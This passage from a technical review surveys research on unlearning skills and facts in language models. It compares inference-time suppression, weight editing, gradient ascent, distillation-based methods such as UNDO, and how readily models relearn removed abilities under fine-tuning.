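Li and colleagues proposed two other ways to suppress coding or mathematics, both of which act only while the model is running. The first, Neuron Adjust, records how strongly each neuron is stimulated by the skill to forget and by the skill to keep. It describes each set of values by an average *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. When the model is later in use and a neuron's value *v* looks more typical of the skill to forget, the method usually replaces it:

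*new value = μ(keep) − σ(keep) × (v − μ(forget)) ÷ σ(forget)*

Suppose a neuron averages 2 on Python and 0 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If its value on a new prompt is 2.5, Neuron Adjust changes it to −0.5 about 95% of the time. In the tests on coding and mathematics, the method adjusted at most 3% of the neurons, choosing those with the largest difference between the two averages.

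The second method, Key Space Detection, uses the outputs of all the neurons in a feed-forward layer together. It draws a box around the outputs typical of the unwanted skill, extending *α* standard deviations from the average in every direction. If the outputs for a new prompt fall inside the box, the model stops and returns a notice that the query is not valid. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box drawn for mathematics contained nearly all the mathematics problems at *α* = 15. Between 15 and 20 it contained all of them and no Python problems, and above 20 it also contained some Python problems.

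Key Space Detection lowered performance on the target skill by more than 80% in most tests, while performance on other skills and general knowledge fell by less than 10%. Li and colleagues report the best of three runs.

Neither method changes the model's weights, so the skill is still there in full. Anyone who downloads the model can bring the skill back without fine-tuning by running the model without the added code. If someone fine-tuned the model with Key Space Detection switched on, coding could also return because the training had shifted the model's outputs outside the box. The low scores show that the methods block a skill well, but those scores can't serve as the starting point of a relearning curve for a skill removed from the weights.

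In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) unlearn by changing the model's weights. To avoid needing a ready-made forget set, they had the model generate one. An automatic search looks for instructions that make the model produce varied material relevant to the target. For coding, this yields examples of the code the model tends to write. They applied the method to coding, entity recognition and toxic language in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

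They then train a small set of added weights on this material, as if to make the model better at the target, and subtract those weights from the model. Next, they train a second set on data to be retained and add it, to repair other abilities. With *θ* for the weights, one cycle of subtraction and repair looks like this:

*θ(new) = θ − μ × forget weights + λ × retain weights*

They choose *μ* so that at least 90% of the target behaviour disappears, or the model loses more of the target than of its other abilities. They choose *λ* so that the repaired model has at least 95% of the general performance it had at the start of the cycle. They can repeat the cycle to remove traces of the target that the previous subtraction missed.

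Both rules rely on scores measured straight after the edit, so a model could meet them and still relearn to code from a few examples. There is some reason to expect this, because the edit subtracts weight changes that improve coding, and an attacker who fine-tunes on code would add changes that also improve it, partly reversing the edit. That reasoning doesn't predict how many examples the attacker would need.

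### Text, code and mathematics after gradient ascent

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, retrained models after unlearning in many settings. They made Yi-6B, an open-weight model, unlearn a mixture of scientific abstracts and GitHub code, and made Qwen2.5-7B unlearn mathematics problems. The study reports one combined score for abstracts and code and uses a different model for mathematics, so it doesn't directly compare facts with skills.

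Its side measurements are more informative. Xu and colleagues also tested Yi-6B on two benchmarks that the unlearning did not target: GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge on which guessing scores 20%. The next table gives the results for gradient ascent. A request is one instruction to unlearn a batch of data. Each cell shows accuracy after unlearning, then accuracy after retraining on the forgotten abstracts and code.

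| Learning rate and number of requests | Abstracts and code | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | 39.6% | 73.1% |
| 0.000003, 100 requests | 16.8% → 80.8% | 12.3% → 39.9% | 69.5% → 73.4% |
| 0.000005, 100 requests | 9.1% → 80.0% | 0.0% → 39.9% | 19.6% → 70.2% |
| 0.00003, 6 requests | 36.3% → 70.5% | 5.8% → 18.4% | 69.1% → 64.5% |
| 0.00003, 100 requests | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 19.3% → 19.7% |

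In the third row, the model lost all of its ability to solve the mathematics problems, then regained it after training on abstracts and code. That material could hardly have taught grade-school word problems well enough to restore the original score, so the model must have retained most of the skill. This result is the nearest equivalent to recovering held-out facts.

But gradient ascent had broken the model much more generally. The model predicted ordinary text extremely badly, so it could not have written out a solution even if it still had the ability to find one. Retraining repaired its writing, and its mathematical performance returned as well. A method that targeted mathematics more precisely might leave less of the skill for retraining to recover.

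The mildest setting reduced the GSM8K score by more than two-thirds and the CommonsenseQA score by only about 5%. This may be because solving a word problem takes several steps, any of which can go wrong, while CommonsenseQA only requires choosing an option. Both scores returned in full, but they were measured only once after retraining, so we can't tell which returned first. CommonsenseQA also tests everyday knowledge, which is different from isolated facts such as dates.

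For mathematics, the outcome again depended heavily on how strong the unlearning was. These are the GSM8K scores for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 80.1% before unlearning. The retraining used the same mathematics problems the model had unlearned.

| Number of requests | Learning rate | After gradient ascent | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| 1 | 0.000006 | 30.2% | 77.6% |
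| 6 | 0.000003 | 0.0% | 83.2% |
| 6 | 0.000005 | 0.0% | 77.8% |
| 6 | 0.00003 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Xu and colleagues also used MATH, a harder test, but its scores are difficult to interpret. The original model scored only 9.0%, and one attempt to unlearn mathematics with NPO raised the score to 24.1%.

After 100 requests at a learning rate of 0.000005, Qwen recovered none of its lost ability in mathematics, while Yi fully recovered abstracts and code. This contrast more likely reflects how badly each model was damaged than a general difference between skills and facts, since Yi also regained its score on GSM8K in the same setting. The unlearned data also differed, as did the tests, because GSM8K requires a correct final answer to a new problem.

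### What the retraining data contributed

Xu and colleagues measured a relearning curve for one unlearned version of Yi-6B by varying the amount and source of the retraining data. Gradient ascent had reduced this model's accuracy on the abstracts and code from 78.9% to zero. The left column gives the amount of retraining data as a share of the size of the forget set.

| Amount of data | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated data |
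|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Retraining on a tenth of the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy. Retraining on unrelated data worked much more slowly at first but eventually restored most of it too, even though that data can't have taught the model the contents of the forgotten documents.

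The accuracy regained by training on unrelated data could come largely from general ability rather than from retained knowledge of the forgotten documents. Predicting an abstract or a program also depends on a general command of English and of programming languages, both of which gradient ascent had destroyed. A model that had never seen these documents would still predict much of their text. After this training, the unlearned model scored almost the same on the forgotten text as the original model did on the retained text (65.5%), though the two bodies of text may not be equally predictable. Testing a model never trained on the forgotten documents would show what accuracy general ability alone can reach.

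Results from the same model also show why testing without fine-tuning can be misleading. Xu and colleagues tried rephrased prompts, a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions), five worked examples in the prompt, and storing the weights at lower precision. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03%, but retraining on the forget set raised it to 78.2% in the same comparison.

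### When forgetting looks irreversible

Xu and colleagues sort these outcomes by two questions. Forgetting is catastrophic if performance collapses on the retained material as well as the forgotten material. It is reversible if retraining brings performance on the forgotten material almost back to its original level. With *E* for a model's score, they measure the remaining loss as:

*remaining loss = E(original model) − E(retrained model)*

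Together, the two questions produce four categories:

| | Forgotten material returns | Forgotten material does not return |
|---|---|---|
| **Retained material survives** | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, non-catastrophic |
| **Retained material collapses** | Reversible, catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |

Developers want the top right category. RMU at a low learning rate came closer to the top left. Accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to 48.9%, then returned to 79.8% after retraining, while accuracy on the retained material started at 65.5% and never fell below 58.6%. Gradient ascent produced both kinds of catastrophic forgetting, depending on the learning rate and number of requests.

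"Irreversible" here means only that retraining, limited to as much data as the forget set contained, failed to restore the score. Longer retraining or a different learning rate might succeed. For a skill such as coding, enough training would presumably restore the score in almost any model that can still learn, even one that had lost the skill completely.

Xu and colleagues found one approach that seemed to reach the desired category. It combined gradient difference with WAGLE, which changes only the weights that most influence the material to forget. On Yi-6B, accuracy on the forgotten abstracts and code fell to 37.8%, and retraining on retained text raised it only to 46.9%. A stronger version lowered accuracy to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it to 31.5%. Retraining Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B on unrelated text gave similar results.

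However, the attacker in these tests had no examples of the forgotten material. In the main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Someone who wants to restore coding can easily find code to train on, so an attack without any is a weak test of whether a skill was removed. Accuracy on retained text also fell, by 9.6 points in the first version and 14.1 in the second.

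Xu and colleagues also looked for a measure of the model's activations that would predict recovery before any retraining. For each layer, they found the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most and measured how far unlearning had shifted the average activation along them, then averaged this distance over all layers. After 100 unlearning requests to Yi-6B, the distance was about 10 and 12 in the two gradient-ascent models that later recovered, and 133 in the one that did not. Accuracy separated them less clearly, because it had fallen to 9.1% in one of the models that recovered.

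The distance is less useful for comparing different models or attacks. Yi-6B recovered fully from a distance of 32, while a version of Llama 3 8B at a distance of 34 stayed at 0.2% after retraining. The milder WAGLE model had a distance of only 12 but regained less than a quarter of what it had lost, probably in part because its retraining data contained none of the forgotten material. Ataee and Triantafillou measured internal change differently and found the opposite tendency.

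## Arithmetic and Korean: relearning measured against models that never learned them

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared unlearned models with models that had never learned the skill, which none of the coding and mathematics experiments above did. The comparison, which covered two skills, let them estimate how much of a skill's return is ordinary learning. They trained small models from scratch, using scaled-down versions of Google's Gemma 2 design.

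### Two skills, each with its own baseline

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 100 million weights | 300 million weights |
| Forget set | Korean web text | Multiplication and division |
| Retain set | English educational web text | Addition and subtraction |
| Original model's training | About 1 billion tokens of each language | All four operations and English text, about 100 million tokens |
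| Baseline's training | The English text only | Addition, subtraction and extra English text, about 100 million tokens |
| Measure | Loss on new text | Accuracy on new problems |
| Data used in the attack | About 8 million tokens | About 2 million tokens |

The researchers generated a million arithmetic problems, some written as equations and others as short stories about marbles or cookies. The baseline model trained on more English in place of the original model's multiplication and division problems, so both models had equally long training and roughly the same amount of addition and subtraction. The Korean baseline is a poorer match because leaving out the Korean text halved its training.

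Loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. The original model's loss on Korean was 3.47, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3%.

Lee and colleagues attacked each model by fine-tuning it on the forget set for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001. They tested the models every five steps and took the best result from the ten runs each time. They did the same for the baseline.

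### Same outputs, different weights

A perfect unlearning method would produce a model that behaves just like the never-trained baseline, which Lee and colleagues call the oracle. In a test they call oracle matching, they gave a trained model that behaviour directly and then checked whether the skill had gone:

1. They took the original model, which had the skill, and a new model with random weights.
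2. They trained both to copy the baseline's predictions on all the training data, including the Korean text or the multiplication problems.
3. They ran the 500-step attack on both of these models, and on the baseline itself.

Training one model to copy another's predictions is called distillation, and the two models are called the student and the teacher. The students minimised the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far their predictions are from the teacher's:

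*divergence = sum over all tokens x of p(x) × ln(p(x) ÷ q(x))*

Here *p*(*x*) is the teacher's probability for token *x* and *q*(*x*) is the student's. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives each 50%. A student that gives them 90% and 10% has a divergence of about 0.51, and a student that also gives each 50% has a divergence of zero.

Both students responded to Korean or to multiplication almost exactly as the baseline did. During the attack, the student that had started as the original model relearned the forget set quickly, while the student that had started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the baseline. This happened in both experiments and at every learning rate.

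The two students had the same design, produced nearly the same outputs, and faced the same attack, but started from different weights. The gap between their curves therefore measures the effects of the original training that remained in the weights but no longer showed in the outputs. Ordinary learning from the attack data can't explain the gap, because it would have helped both students.

Some of the gap may come from extra training rather than leftover multiplication, though. The student that started as the original model had gone through two rounds of training, pretraining and then distillation, while the other had gone through only one. Longer training can make a model faster at learning related things it has never seen, as it did with Marosi and Antal's chess models. To tell how much each contributed, we would need a second model pretrained without the skill and then distilled in the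 same way.

### The baseline got halfway on its own

Under the strongest attack, even the never-trained baseline reached about 50% on multiplication and division. The researchers note this as a sign of how severe the attack was. It also affects how we should interpret a skill's recovery. If an unlearned model rose from almost nothing back to the original model's 86.8%, a model that had never practised multiplication would have made more than half of the same gain.

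The recovery scores for coding, mathematics and entity recognition in the previous section include an unknown amount of this ordinary learning. The amount might be smaller than here because those tasks are harder, or larger because some of those models started out more capable.

The baseline had an advantage because it could already read numbers, add, subtract and follow the story problems. The educational web pages it was trained on probably also contained a little multiplication, so calling it "never trained" may be slightly too strong.

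The problems also covered a narrow range. Multiplication used only whole numbers from 1 to 20, which gives 400 ordered pairs, and division reversed products of the same kind. The attack went through 7,500 short passages, about a quarter of them from the multiplication and division set. If each of those contained at least one problem, the model saw at least nearly 1,900 problems, more than twice the number of different combinations.

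Lee and colleagues held back questions for the test, but they don't describe holding back pairs of numbers. A test question about 12 boxes of 7 cookies could therefore have the same answer as the training equation 12 × 7. A model could do well by memorising a times table, without learning any procedure that works for larger numbers, so the arithmetic "skill" is partly a collection of a few hundred facts. Predicting Korean also takes both a skill and facts, because grammar is a procedure shared across sentences, while a model has to learn vocabulary word by word.

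### Distilling into new weights

A developer who already had a model that never learned the skill would not need unlearning. Lee and colleagues' method, Unlearn-and-Distill, therefore unlearns the skill from an existing model in the usual way, then trains a model with random weights to copy the result.

They tried it with gradient difference, RMU and maximum entropy (MaxEnt), which trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on the forget set. In the arithmetic model, ten updates with MaxEnt lowered accuracy from 86.8% to 1.3% on multiplication and division, and from 87.5% to 79.5% on addition and subtraction. In the language model, the loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38. Guessing uniformly from Gemma's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.45, so the model's predictions showed almost no knowledge of Korean. The loss on English rose only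 from 4.94 to 4.99.

All of these unlearned models recovered the skill quickly under relearning attacks. Their distilled students relearned it more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the baseline that had never learned it. The unlearned models' weights therefore still contained much of the skill, but training students on their predictions transferred little of it.

The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where the student relearned more slowly than the unlearned teacher but clearly faster than the baseline. The RMU teacher had kept more of the removed skills than the MaxEnt teacher, with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, and had lost more of the skills it was meant to retain, with accuracy on addition and subtraction down to about 62%.

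A teacher can also pass on a skill that it doesn't visibly use. In a separate test, the same team made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it into another small model. The student still relearned quickly under attack, which wouldn't have happened if they had removed the tree stories from the training data. A teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, including those it would never output, and these probabilities may have carried enough information about trees.

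The method needs few labelled examples. The unlearning step in the language experiment used less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering would require deciding whether each document belongs to the forget set. The method does not reduce computation, because the students received as many updates as the original models had in pretraining.

### Trading compute for resistance

Lee and colleagues also tried starting the student partway between the unlearned model and random weights. They call this method UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. After unlearning, it damages every weight in the model:

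*θ(damaged) = (1 − α) × θ(unlearned) + α × β × N*

*N* is random noise of the kind developers use to set a new model's starting weights. The mixing coefficient *α*, from 0 to 1, sets how much of the old weights to remove, and *β* sets the strength of the noise. When *α* and *β* are both 1, none of the old weights remain and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill.

Lee and colleagues used *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1 in their main comparison. With these settings, an invented weight of 0.50 and an invented noise value of −0.30 give a damaged weight of 0.182. The old weight contributes 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.200, and the noise contributes 0.6 × 0.1 × −0.30 = −0.018. Most of the damage in this case comes from shrinking the weight. When Lee and colleagues varied the two settings separately, *α* mattered much more than *β*, and shrinking without noise could also work.

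The damaged model then learns to copy the unlearned model as it was before the damage. Training stops when the damaged model reaches 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data. More damage takes longer to repair.

To compare settings, the researchers placed each model on a scale between plain unlearning and retraining without the forget data:

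*robustness = (P(UNDO) − P(unlearned)) ÷ (P(baseline) − P(unlearned))*

*P* is performance on the forget set after the attack. If the attack brought the unlearned model to 85%, the UNDO model to 60% and the baseline to 50% (the 85% and 60% are invented), the robustness would be 25 ÷ 35, or about 0.71. This scale subtracts the recovery that any model could achieve by learning the skill from scratch.

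Damaging the models more made them more resistant to relearning, but it also took more compute. In the language experiment, robustness rose roughly in line with compute. UNDO achieved around half of retraining's robustness with about 30% of its compute, and matched it with 60 to 80%. This is a real saving, but even 30% of the cost of pretraining a large commercial model would be a huge sum.

It took more damage to slow the relearning of arithmetic than of Korean. An *α* of 0.2 noticeably slowed the return of Korean, while multiplication and division needed at least 0.55. This difference could have several causes besides arithmetic being stored more securely, because the arithmetic model was three times the size and had about a twentieth of the training, and the researchers measured one skill by loss and the other by accuracy.

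Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO with two methods designed to withstand fine-tuning. One was RepNoise, which Deeb and Roger had also found easy to reverse. The other, sharpness-aware minimization, favours weights where small changes have little effect on the model's behaviour, so a short period of retraining should restore less of what was removed. Both methods lost much of their effect over 500 steps of retraining, and UNDO resisted retraining better in the language and arithmetic experiments.

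### Does removing a skill require damage?

In the personal essay *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, draws a more pessimistic conclusion. He argues that a network learns weights that are useful for prediction, and that the same weights support many abilities at once, so removing one ability means rebuilding much of what the others depend on. Most unlearning methods barely change the weights, which leaves the structure in place for fine-tuning to reconnect. Lee suspects that no method will ever remove an ability robustly with little compute. He thinks robust removal requires sufficient damage to the weights, but that such damage doesn't guarantee it.

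The oracle-matching test shows that a model can behave like one that never had a skill and still relearn it quickly, so training a model's outputs is not enough to prevent this. The test covered only one way of changing the outputs, so it doesn't show that every low-compute method must fail. Methods that change the weights in some other way might still work.

Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays are another apparent exception. After gradient difference, a method that takes little compute, their attack recovered almost none of them. But Llama 3 had learned the birthdays in a short round of fine-tuning, and perhaps nothing else in the model depended on them. Lee's argument is about abilities acquired in pretraining, and facts learned then were just as hard to keep from returning.

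### WMDP and arithmetic side by side

Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. This time they used Gemma 2 2B, a released model with about two billion weights, and unlearned the material with MaxEnt or RMU before damaging the weights.

| | Multiplication and division | WMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Built for the experiment, 300 million weights | Gemma 2 2B |
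| Damage in the main comparison (*α*) | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Noise (*β*) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Distillation data as a share of pretraining data | About 20% | 0.015% |
| Never-trained baseline | Yes | No |
| Score from guessing | Close to 0% | 25% |
| Relearning after UNDO | Slower than after plain unlearning | Slower than after plain unlearning |
| Compared with other robust methods | Clearly better | Similar overall |

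The attacks on WMDP were more varied. Some fine-tuned the model on documents and others on questions and answers, using short or long passages. A few first shrank every weight by 5%, which worked especially well against RepNoise. For each unlearning method, the researchers reported the attack that recovered the most.

UNDO slowed relearning for both subjects and both unlearning methods, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, by almost 5% on average. Given this loss, UNDO offered about the same trade-off between resistance to relearning and general ability as competing methods.

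The researchers blame the small amount of distillation data. They had 300 million tokens to repair a model that Google had trained on two trillion, and at higher levels of damage the repair failed:

| Damage (*α*) | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At the level of damage that worked well for arithmetic, the model scored no better than chance on MMLU. Lee and colleagues expect that a company with the original pretraining data and much more compute might be able to repair the model, but they have not shown this.

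The two sets of results can't be read as a comparison of skills with facts, because the models differ in size and training, and UNDO damaged them to different degrees. Lee and colleagues also used WMDP's biology and cybersecurity tests in full, including code-tracing questions, so the results for facts partly reflect skill. Most importantly, there is no version of Gemma 2 2B that never read about biology or hacking. The arithmetic baseline shows that ordinary learning can account for about 50% accuracy after the attack, but we have no such figure for WMDP. We also can't tell how much of the UNDO model's slower relearning was due to its being a worse model.

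A fair test within this design would need one small model that learned both a skill and a set of invented facts in pretraining, and two more models, one pretrained without the skill and the other without the facts. Researchers could then make the first model unlearn both, and plot its relearning curve for each against the curve of the model that had never learned it.

### A language lost through disuse

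A model can also lose a skill without any attempt to remove it, by training on something else for long enough. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied this in speech-recognition models to explain a finding about people adopted into another country as children. Many of them can't speak or understand their birth language, but they relearn its sounds faster than others learn them.

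The models had about 109 million weights and were trained to transcribe English, French or German speech, with around 1,000 hours of recordings in each language. In the main example, a model was trained on German for 8,400 updates and then only on French. Within about 4,000 further updates, it had lost its ability to transcribe German. It predicted the next piece of a German transcript correctly 25.9% of the time, compared with 25.4% when the researchers replaced the audio with shuffled input, so it was making almost no use of the audio. Its accuracy on French eventually reached 93.6%, almost the same as the 93.7% of a model trained only on French.

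Plantinga and colleagues then trained the model on German again and counted the updates it needed to reach 70%. It needed 14.3% fewer than models previously trained only on French, and 12.8% fewer than models trained on English and then French.

The English-first models provide a control that oracle matching lacked. They had also learned one language, lost it and learned another, so any general benefit of varied training should have helped them too. If a French-only model took 1,000 updates (an invented figure), the German-first model would take 857 and the English-first model about 983. Nearly all of the German-first model's reduction therefore came from its earlier exposure to German.

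To locate this advantage in the network, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the 12 layers that process the audio to identify individual speech sounds. The classifiers did best in layers 5 to 8. But the German-first model's lead over the French-only model was largest in layers 1 to 4, which respond to more basic features of the audio, and disappeared by the last four layers.

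A trace that a classifier can detect may have no effect on what the model does, as Rupa and Andy's work on memorised text showed. Plantinga and colleagues therefore also swapped groups of layers between the German-first and French-only models. They adjusted the transplanted layers with some French training so that they worked with the rest of the model, then retrained the models on German. Swapping layers 1 to 4 reduced the German-first model's advantage more than swapping either of the later groups, which is good evidence that the early layers caused most of that advantage.

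Longer initial training on German did not always leave a stronger trace. On average across four language pairs, the similarity between the models' early layers and those of a model trained only on the first language peaked after 5,000 to 6,700 updates and had fallen slightly by 8,400. Only in the models that went from English to French did longer exposure leave a stronger trace.

Plantinga and colleagues think the early layers keep what they first learned because changing them would disrupt all the later layers, which build on them. Fewer layers depend on the higher ones, so new training can overwrite those more freely. On this account, what survived was knowledge of German sounds rather than German words. They expect grammar to leave a weaker trace, but they tested neither grammar nor individual facts. The three languages are also closely related, so the early layers may have needed to change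 less than they would after a switch to Korean, for example.

The saving was modest compared with the savings seen after deliberate unlearning. In Chen and colleagues' test on invented authors, the RMU model recovered more in one pass through the data than the never-trained baseline learned in ten. The tasks and models differ too much for a precise comparison, but long training on French appears to have removed far more of the model's German than RMU removed of its model's knowledge about the invented authors.

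## Grammar, chess rules, Rust and capital cities: skills and facts tested with one method

Marosi and Antal, whose chess models appeared earlier as a warning about baselines, come closest to a fair comparison of a skill with a set of facts. They withheld subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to fit the subject) and the capitals of countries from a language model with seven billion weights. They then supplied each separately, measured how much text the model needed to learn it, and repeated the test with a second model.

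Neither model had learned agreement or the capitals before, so this part of the study measures first learning in a capable model, not relearning. Marosi and Antal also tested models that had learned and then lost agreement or one of two other skills, but they did not run this test for capitals.

### How to withhold a skill and keep the text

Marosi and Antal's method, target thinning, ignores the training error at chosen tokens, which they call the skill's targets, but keeps those tokens in the text. A model trained without the capital-city targets still reads "Paris" in "The capital of France is Paris, on the Seine" and uses the word to predict what follows, but training doesn't correct it for failing to predict "Paris" itself.

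To teach the model the skill later, the researchers continued training from a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint), with the targets counted again. The last column of the table gives the score at which they considered the skill acquired.

| Material | Withheld targets | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess games | Moves that answer a check | Probability of a legal move | 0.60 |
| Molecules written as text | Digits that close a ring of atoms | Probability of the right digit | 0.60 |
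| Web text: agreement | "Is" or "are", "was" or "were", "has" or "have" | Probability of the right form against its partner | 0.85 |
| Web text: capitals | The capital's name, up to 128 tokens after the country | Probability of the right capital among 102 answers | 0.20 |

They call the result the acquisition cost. It is the number of tokens the model needs to reach the level once the targets are back in the training text, as a share of the number a new model of the same size needs. Both counts include all training tokens, not just those from the targets.

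### What a model learns from everything else

A model can learn much of a skill without being corrected on it. One chess model with 64 million weights was never corrected on replies to check during training. It put 48% of its probability on moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, while a fully trained model put 2% there. But when Marosi and Antal compared only the legal replies, the first model gave the highest probability to the move actually played in 64% of positions, close to the fully trained model's 68%. Picking at random would have given 30%.

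Over the first million tokens of training after the targets returned, about a third of the probability shifted away from moves that ignored the check, while the ranking of the legal replies hardly changed. The model already ranked good replies above bad ones and mostly needed to learn that a player in check must respond to it.

Its training games still included other players' replies to check. Marosi and Antal therefore also trained models only on games without any checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the played reply above the other legal ones 65 to 68% of the time, compared with 68 to 71% for fully trained models.

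Marosi and Antal call this contribution from the rest of the text corpus support. Their formula uses odds, meaning a probability divided by one minus that probability. If a model trains with a fraction *f* of the targets, its odds of a correct answer should be:

*odds(f) = f × odds(all targets) + (1 − f) × odds(no targets)*

The comparison holds the models' background loss equal, which is their average error on all the other tokens. Corpus support, *τ*, follows from the models at the two extremes:

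*τ ÷ (1 + τ) = odds(no targets) ÷ odds(all targets)*

As an invented example, suppose a fully trained model is right 90% of the time (odds of 9) and a model trained without any targets is right 50% of the time (odds of 1). Corpus support is then 0.125. A model trained on a tenth of the targets should have odds of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, or a probability of about 64%. It has a fifth of the full odds with a tenth of the examples because the rest of the text also contributes to the odds.

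In small chess models, the formula predicted the change in log odds with a typical error of 0.04, without any fitted parameters. It also worked for capitals in the large models when they kept 30% of the targets, with an error of 0.14, compared with a difference of 0.31 between the two runs. Assuming no corpus support raised the error to 0.61. For six other skills, including agreement, the formula's errors ranged from 0.26 to 1.7, so it fitted capitals better than most of the skills.

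Unlike the dates in Deeb and Roger's experiment, capitals are not isolated facts. "Paris" and "France" occur together in many passages that don't state which city is the capital, and the models still received the withheld answers as input. They had therefore already learned some of the association when the capital targets came back.

### A chess skill with separable parts

One smaller chess test suggests that practising part of a skill may not restore all of it. Marosi and Antal took a model that had never seen a check and gave it 3,072 examples of replies to checks by a knight. A player can't block a knight's check, so the legal replies are to move the king or capture the knight. Marosi and Antal then tested the model on new knight checks and on positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

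| Training examples | Legal-move probability, knight checks | Legal-move probability, forced blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Replies to knight checks | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Forced blocks | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary moves | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Each kind of training helped with its own positions and did nothing for the other kind. The evidence for this split is limited, with one run per row and only 92 forced-block positions. Deeb and Roger could not find such a split for coding. Marosi and Antal used theirs only to study new learning, but an experimenter could also unlearn both parts of the chess skill, retrain on knight checks and see whether forced blocks return too. This would be the skill equivalent of testing on held-out facts.

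### Scrambled answers

Marosi and Antal call the scrambled chess moves described earlier the permuted rule. They ran the same kind of control on capitals by giving each country another country's capital according to a fixed rule, so that France might always go with Lima. A new model needed 1.29 times as many tokens for the false capitals as for the true ones. The ratio was 12.3 starting from the most advanced checkpoint and 3.9 starting from the one before it. The large model's advantage with capitals was therefore mostly specific to the true answers. But some of the 12-fold difference could come from the model having to override the true associations it had learned. Marosi and Antal ran this control on only one of the two large models, and not at all for agreement.

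Another chess test shows how small a weight change the models needed to regain the skill. Marosi and Antal returned the targets to a 64-million-weight model, stopped training once it reached the level, and recorded how its weights had changed. They subtracted the changes that occurred in a matching run without the returned targets, then added the remainder, about 1.5% of the size of the weights, to other checkpoints from the same run. This raised the legal-move probability of all the later checkpoints to between 0.58 and 0.65 without any training. Adding the equivalent change for the scrambled moves worked only at the checkpoint it came from.

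### Agreement and capitals in the same models

Marosi and Antal's main comparison used six checkpoints from each of the two large models, which differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training text. They continued training from each checkpoint twice, once with the capital targets restored and once with the agreement targets restored. The figures in the table are for capitals, with the number of tokens in brackets.

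| Training before the return | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 billion tokens | Not reached | Not reached |
| 0.76 billion | Not reached | Not reached |
| 1.07 billion | Not reached | Not reached |
| 1.52 billion | 15.2% (254 million) | 22.3% (363 million) |
| 2.15 billion | 11.0% (183 million) | 12.3% (200 million) |
| 3.36 billion | 1.8% (30 million) | 1.1% (18 million) |

Agreement reached its level from all six checkpoints. This took 2.7 to 4.0% in the first model and 2.7 to 5.6% in the second.

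By this measure, agreement returned more dependably, but capitals returned faster from the last checkpoint. Agreement needed fewer tokens from every checkpoint, though, at roughly 2 to 4 million compared with at least 18 million for capitals. The percentage for capitals is small because it is divided by the number of tokens a new model needs to learn them, about 1.65 billion, compared with about 76 million for agreement.

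The models also had little room to learn agreement any faster. Each training step processed about 262,000 tokens, so if the agreement runs used the same batches as the capital runs, the models learned agreement in roughly 8 to 16 steps. A single step is already a third of a percent of the training a new model needs. Learning capitals from the last checkpoint took 67 and 114 steps.

Counting tokens doesn't settle the matter either, because the two sets of targets are not equally common. "Is" and "was" appear constantly in ordinary English, while a page may not name a single capital, so a million tokens of web text contain far more practice in agreement than in capitals. The gap would shrink and might reverse if we counted examples instead, but Marosi and Antal don't report how many capital targets the models saw.

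### Why capitals failed from the early checkpoints

Too little training is a simpler explanation for the failures in the first three rows than facts being harder to acquire than skills. A new model trained on everything, including capitals, needed about 1.65 billion tokens to reach the level, and the first three checkpoints had been trained on much less. Marosi and Antal gave each continuation up to 592 million tokens, which would have brought the third checkpoint to a total of 1.67 billion, barely enough even for a model trained on capitals from the beginning.

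A new model learns agreement after about 76 million tokens, and the earliest checkpoint had already been trained on seven times as many. The experiment therefore tested every model long after it would normally have learned agreement, but tested some models before they would normally have learned capitals.

Marosi and Antal measure this kind of readiness by what they call logit distance, which compares the required level with the score of a fully trained model at the same background loss:

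*distance = log odds of the required level − log odds of the fully trained model's score*

Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For capitals, the required level of 0.20 has log odds of −1.39. If the fully trained model scores 0.40 (an invented figure), its log odds are −0.41 and the distance is −0.98. A negative distance means a model with all the targets would already have passed the level.

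They fitted a line to 312 returns of chess, agreement and molecule skills in models with up to 431 million weights. Below a distance of zero, the line is:

*cost = 10^(−0.53 + 0.97 × distance)*

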